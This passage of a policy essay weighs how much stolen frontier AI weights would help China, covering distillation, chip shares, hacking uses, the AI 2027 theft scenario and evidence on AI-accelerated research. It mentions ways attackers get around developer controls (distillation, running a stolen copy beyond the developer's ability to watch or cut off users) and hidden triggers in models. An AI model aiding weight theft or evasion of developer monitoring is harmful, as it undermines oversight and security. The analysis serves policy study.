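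CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights and that distillation gets around those defences. If a rival can learn much of what a model does by questioning it, stealing the weights adds less. But developers can try to counter distillation. The three agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers. According to an article that Ding summarised in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Anthropic hid code in its Claude Code programming tool to identify Chinese users, and after people noticed, it announced that it would remove the code. If such measures start to work, theft will look more attractive.

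### Chips to run the model

A thief also needs inference compute, the chips and power needed to run a trained model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of AI computing capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent. If both countries gave the same fraction of their capacity to the same model and ran it equally efficiently, China could run it at about 16 percent of the American volume.

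Other estimates are similar. The commentary puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold, though its shares imply a factor of about 6.4. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gives the United States 74 percent of high-end capacity and China 14 percent, so China could handle about 19 percent of the American volume. That figure would fall to 9 percent under a study cited by Anthropic, in which the United States would have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightened its controls.

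RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has. By this reasoning, China could steal the world's best model and still lack the chips to run it for most of its firms. But the same shortage limits China's own models. A better model could improve whatever work the available chips do, unless it needed much more computing power for each task. Theft would also save China the computing power needed for training, though probably not a large share of its total capacity, since even American companies spent only a fraction of theirs on training frontier models.

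A country's total computing capacity also matters much less for work that needs few copies of the model, such as hacking. A country with a sixth of America's capacity could still run many copies for a purpose it considered urgent.

China's chip shortage is also not permanent. RAND says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei through a proxy, in breach of export controls. Together, the dies were equivalent to roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips. In July 2026, Ding's newsletter ChinAI noted that the Chinese company Meituan had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

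Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may limit ordinary Chinese AI more than it limits the use of a stolen model, which a government would probably hesitate to load onto foreign computers anyway. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls can buy time but may not contain a technology permanently.

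This part of the argument fits awkwardly with Ding's criticism of export controls. A shortage of chips is one of the main reasons a stolen model would be of limited use to China, and the controls are partly responsible for that shortage. Someone who relied on his theory for reassurance about stolen weights would therefore have more reason than he does to keep the controls.

### When theft would be worth more

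The five-month illustration assumes a single theft. A spy with lasting access could take each new model on release, which would keep China about two months behind the frontier instead of seven for as long as the access lasted. Banerjee suggests that thieves might get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security, but he would not be surprised if they got many.

The illustration also assumes that the model is already on sale. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, and outsiders can't distil them during that time. If a company kept a model to itself for three months and China stole it at the start, the head start would grow from five months to eight. Banerjee thinks such a theft could be valuable if the model greatly speeds up AI research. A temporary lead might then start to reinforce itself, which doesn't happen in any of Ding's historical cases. RAND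 has studied this possibility under the name "decisive economic advantage".

The theory itself also gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. If wide adoption brings more power than invention, a country that adopts technology well has the most to gain from copying other people's inventions. The United States before 1914 was behind Germany in science but still got more out of new technology. Ding told EIG that openness helps a country because its firms can quickly adapt what someone else has pioneered. A country with excellent engineers and many firms ready to use AI could do the same with a stolen model, and might get more from it than the country that paid to develop it.

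The theory is therefore a reason to doubt the value of stolen weights only if the thief is poor at adopting technology or could get a similar model without stealing. For China, the second condition has better support. The evidence on Chinese adoption is mixed, but Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of American ones for years.

Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could widen that gap to between 12 and 24 months. If China still needed two months to put a stolen model into use, a single theft would then save it 10 to 22 months instead of five. The policies that Anthropic recommends for protecting the American lead would therefore also make its weights more worth stealing.

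## Why others think stolen weights could matter greatly

People who think stolen weights would matter greatly mostly have two kinds of user in mind, hacking units and AI laboratories. Both can make use of five months with a better model without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise, even though those months may do little for a country's productivity over twenty years.

### Hackers and armed forces

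In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the USCC in April that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. He leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity. He said leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in finding software flaws. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found flaws, which makes them more tempting targets.

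Finding security flaws with AI requires very little diffusion. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. One organisation achieved this without changes in the rest of the economy, and attackers looking for flaws might benefit just as quickly. Even a five-month lead could have lasting effects, because an intruder who enters a network in that time may still be there afterwards.

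However, Lohn calls China's incentives mixed. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while China is trying to get cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible. China blocks American AI services and, as of April, had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn suggests that Beijing also worries that foreign models may reflect their makers' views or contain hidden triggers. That would be a good reason not to use a stolen model in a power grid, but a weaker reason not to use it to search for flaws in other countries' software.

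In April, Lohn still considered AI's boost to Chinese intrusions "more hypothetical than realized". Chinese attackers had already used Anthropic's models against real targets without stealing the weights. But Anthropic could watch those attackers and cut them off, which it could not do to someone running a stolen copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives this loss of control as one reason to guard weights. Another is that a thief avoids most of the cost of a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND treats protecting weights as a matter of national security as well as commercial property. It also thinks good security takes years to build, so companies should start before they have a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, an argument that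 doesn't require a fast takeoff.

Anthropic makes a broader claim about armed forces, that a government could field a new AI capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This directly challenges Ding, although Anthropic's paper is about chips and distillation, not theft. Its evidence includes the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models, but purchases are a poor sign of how well soldiers use something, as the sales of DeepSeek machines to hospitals and local governments suggested. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. It ranks model quality first, but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

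### Speeding up the thief's own research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects China to steal the most important early models. In his essay *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he says that if AI transforms the world soon, he thinks American companies won't have had time to build adequate security. He expects a model that speeds up the labour of AI research tenfold to be easy to steal. He thinks a model better than top human experts would be harder to steal, but a state would probably still succeed. He expects security to hold only for models far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems will have helped to improve security by then.

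If both countries end up with the same models, the remaining differences between them are computing power, how long each takes to adapt to the models and how well each uses them. Greenblatt considers computing power the most important, because AI systems can themselves speed up adaptation. He and Ding therefore agree that having the models doesn't decide which country gets ahead, but they disagree about whether people and institutions will continue to slow adaptation.

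The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows such a theft month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a model that triples the speed of its research into better algorithms, and China steals it in February 2027. By August, China's leading laboratory has adapted the stolen model and trained it further, but still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It is two months behind, and its AI systems speed up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. From then on, it will have to train its own models.

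China's lag shrinks from about six months before the theft to two months, but its models are probably further behind in what they can do. Before the theft, OpenBrain's research into algorithms was running at only 1.5 times its ordinary speed, so six months contained about nine months of ordinary progress. By the summer of 2027 the speed-up has risen from 10 to 25 times, so two months contain between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

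Russia does worse in the scenario. It fails to get the weights, and although it regularly steals research secrets, it has no leading AI project that could use them. This closely resembles Ding's point that what a country can do with a technology depends on what it already has, though his point is about economies rather than laboratories.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. The scenario shows what follows from its assumptions, but it is not evidence that they are true.

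### A worked example

Suppose a stolen model makes the thief's research five times faster, and the thief uses it for five months before it would have had an equally good model anyway. In those five months it does as much research as it would normally do in 25, and the extra 20 months of research are worth much more than five months of better office software.

But the developer has the same model. Suppose also that the developer's extra chips let it make twice as much progress as the thief in an ordinary month. The table measures everything in months of the developer's ordinary progress.

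| Over five months | Ordinary pace | Speed-up | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief without the stolen model | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 months |
| Thief with the stolen model | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 months |
| Developer | 1 | 5 | 25 months |

The theft helps the thief a great deal by cutting the growth in the developer's lead from 22.5 months to 12.5, but the lead still grows. Anthropic expects the same pattern in practice, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

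A fivefold speed-up of research also wouldn't make AI as a whole improve five times faster. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up. It estimates that speeding up research on algorithms tenfold would make overall progress about five times faster. By the same reasoning, a fivefold speed-up would make overall progress about three times faster, and the thief's 25 months would shrink to 15. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out.

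The thief may not need to close the gap, though. A government that wants to break into foreign networks or hold off a stronger army needs only a model good enough for that purpose. An opponent with a better model could improve its defences, but might not do so everywhere in time.

### Ding's replies

Ding told EIG that fast takeoff is the main objection he hears from the American national security community. In that scenario, he said, AI systems build better ones until a country has "an army of a hundred million programmers" that can carry out cyberattacks and give it a decisive military advantage. He answers by asking which earlier technologies AI resembles and how countries competed over them. His critics, he said, draw more on what they see inside leading laboratories. He doesn't think either approach is "definitively wrong" and would like the debate to include more of both.

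Ding expects AI to spread slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that a stolen model would transform the Chinese economy within a year. His argument is less convincing for laboratories that already build and use AI every day, because they have the least adapting to do.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021; journal version 2023) argues that general-purpose technologies change military power in three ways. They have many uses across the services, they raise the productivity of the industries that supply an army, and their largest effects come only after decades. An army therefore needs a strong civilian industry in the technology. Ding and Dafoe don't count acquiring a single electric dynamo as diffusion, and by analogy, acquiring a single weights file wouldn't count either.

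Ding and Dafoe's main example is Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Britain gained far more from military electrification, because Russia's electrical industry was weak. Russia reached Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person only in 1930. Ding and Dafoe use the case to argue against scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly to weaker armies and even out the balance of power.

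Yet Ding and Dafoe's history also includes a case that supports the other side. During the First World War, British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages, which led to the exposure of the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico. Ding and Dafoe call this arguably the most powerful demonstration of how electricity shaped the war. A small group did this before electricity had its main effect on factories. The case shows that a few specialists can have a large strategic effect long before a technology has spread through the economy. It doesn't show that a newcomer could have done the same with a stolen machine, because the codebreakers depended on decades of earlier work on telegraphy and radio. China, however, already has skilled hackers and AI researchers, so it is closer to Britain's position than to Russia's.

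The military argument is therefore strongest for broad changes, such as re-equipping an army or redesigning its logistics. It is much less reassuring about espionage and hacking.

### Does AI spread faster than electricity did?

If AI can do the work of the engineers a country lacks, it eases the bottleneck at the centre of Ding's theory. Stolen weights would then help even a country that is bad at adopting technology, unless it had a free model that was nearly as good.

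Tests on real work give some idea of how close AI is to that. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65 percent on average. They noted that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Ding's theory predicts slow economic effects, but these are only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because people who expect one think the large effects will come suddenly, once AI systems pass some threshold of ability.

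In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported results for six recent models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. A firm would still need someone competent to check the models' work, which supports Ding's thesis. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in under a month.

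Epoch's standard is also high for this question. A small manufacturer with no AI engineer might gain a lot from a model that does four-fifths of an engineer's job, provided someone notices the fifth it doesn't do. Ding acknowledged to EIG that adopting AI might depend more on communicating well with AI agents than on engineering skills.

The most informative test would compare firms that have AI engineers with similar firms that don't. If the firms without AI engineers adopted AI as fast and gained as much, Ding's emphasis on skills would look outdated. His timetable would also look outdated if productivity rose within a few years in many unrelated industries. But if models keep improving through the early 2030s while the gains stay concentrated in software and a few other fields, people who expect AI to remove its own bottlenecks should become less confident.

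### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Few people doubt that AI systems help to develop their successors, but they disagree about how much. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

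One would expect such a break if AI had begun to accelerate research. But the data cover one company, which measured the loss on its own code, and the break could have other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break came from ordinary human research combined with a backlog of unused computing power. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

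In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), another LessWrong writer reached a similar conclusion from Epoch's index of general capabilities. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Coding agents were still poor in 2024, so they can't explain the first speed-up. Both companies may simply have learned to train models to reason, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

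Loss can also miss progress. When Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, he explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In METR's capability update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a related problem: the skills that matter for AI research are growing quickly while evaluators struggle to keep their tests current.

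The evidence is therefore compatible with AI greatly speeding up research, but doesn't establish that. If AI does have this effect, a stolen model would be more useful to the thief's laboratory but would also become obsolete sooner.

An AI company could produce better evidence by running similar research projects on the same number of chips, some with its best model and some with a much weaker one. If the best model made the work several times faster, Ding would have reason to treat AI research as an exception to his historical pattern. If the projects finished at nearly the same time because they were all waiting for experiments to run, the case for stealing a model to speed up research would be much weaker. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. If that happens at several laboratories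 at once, a backlog at OpenAI can't explain it.
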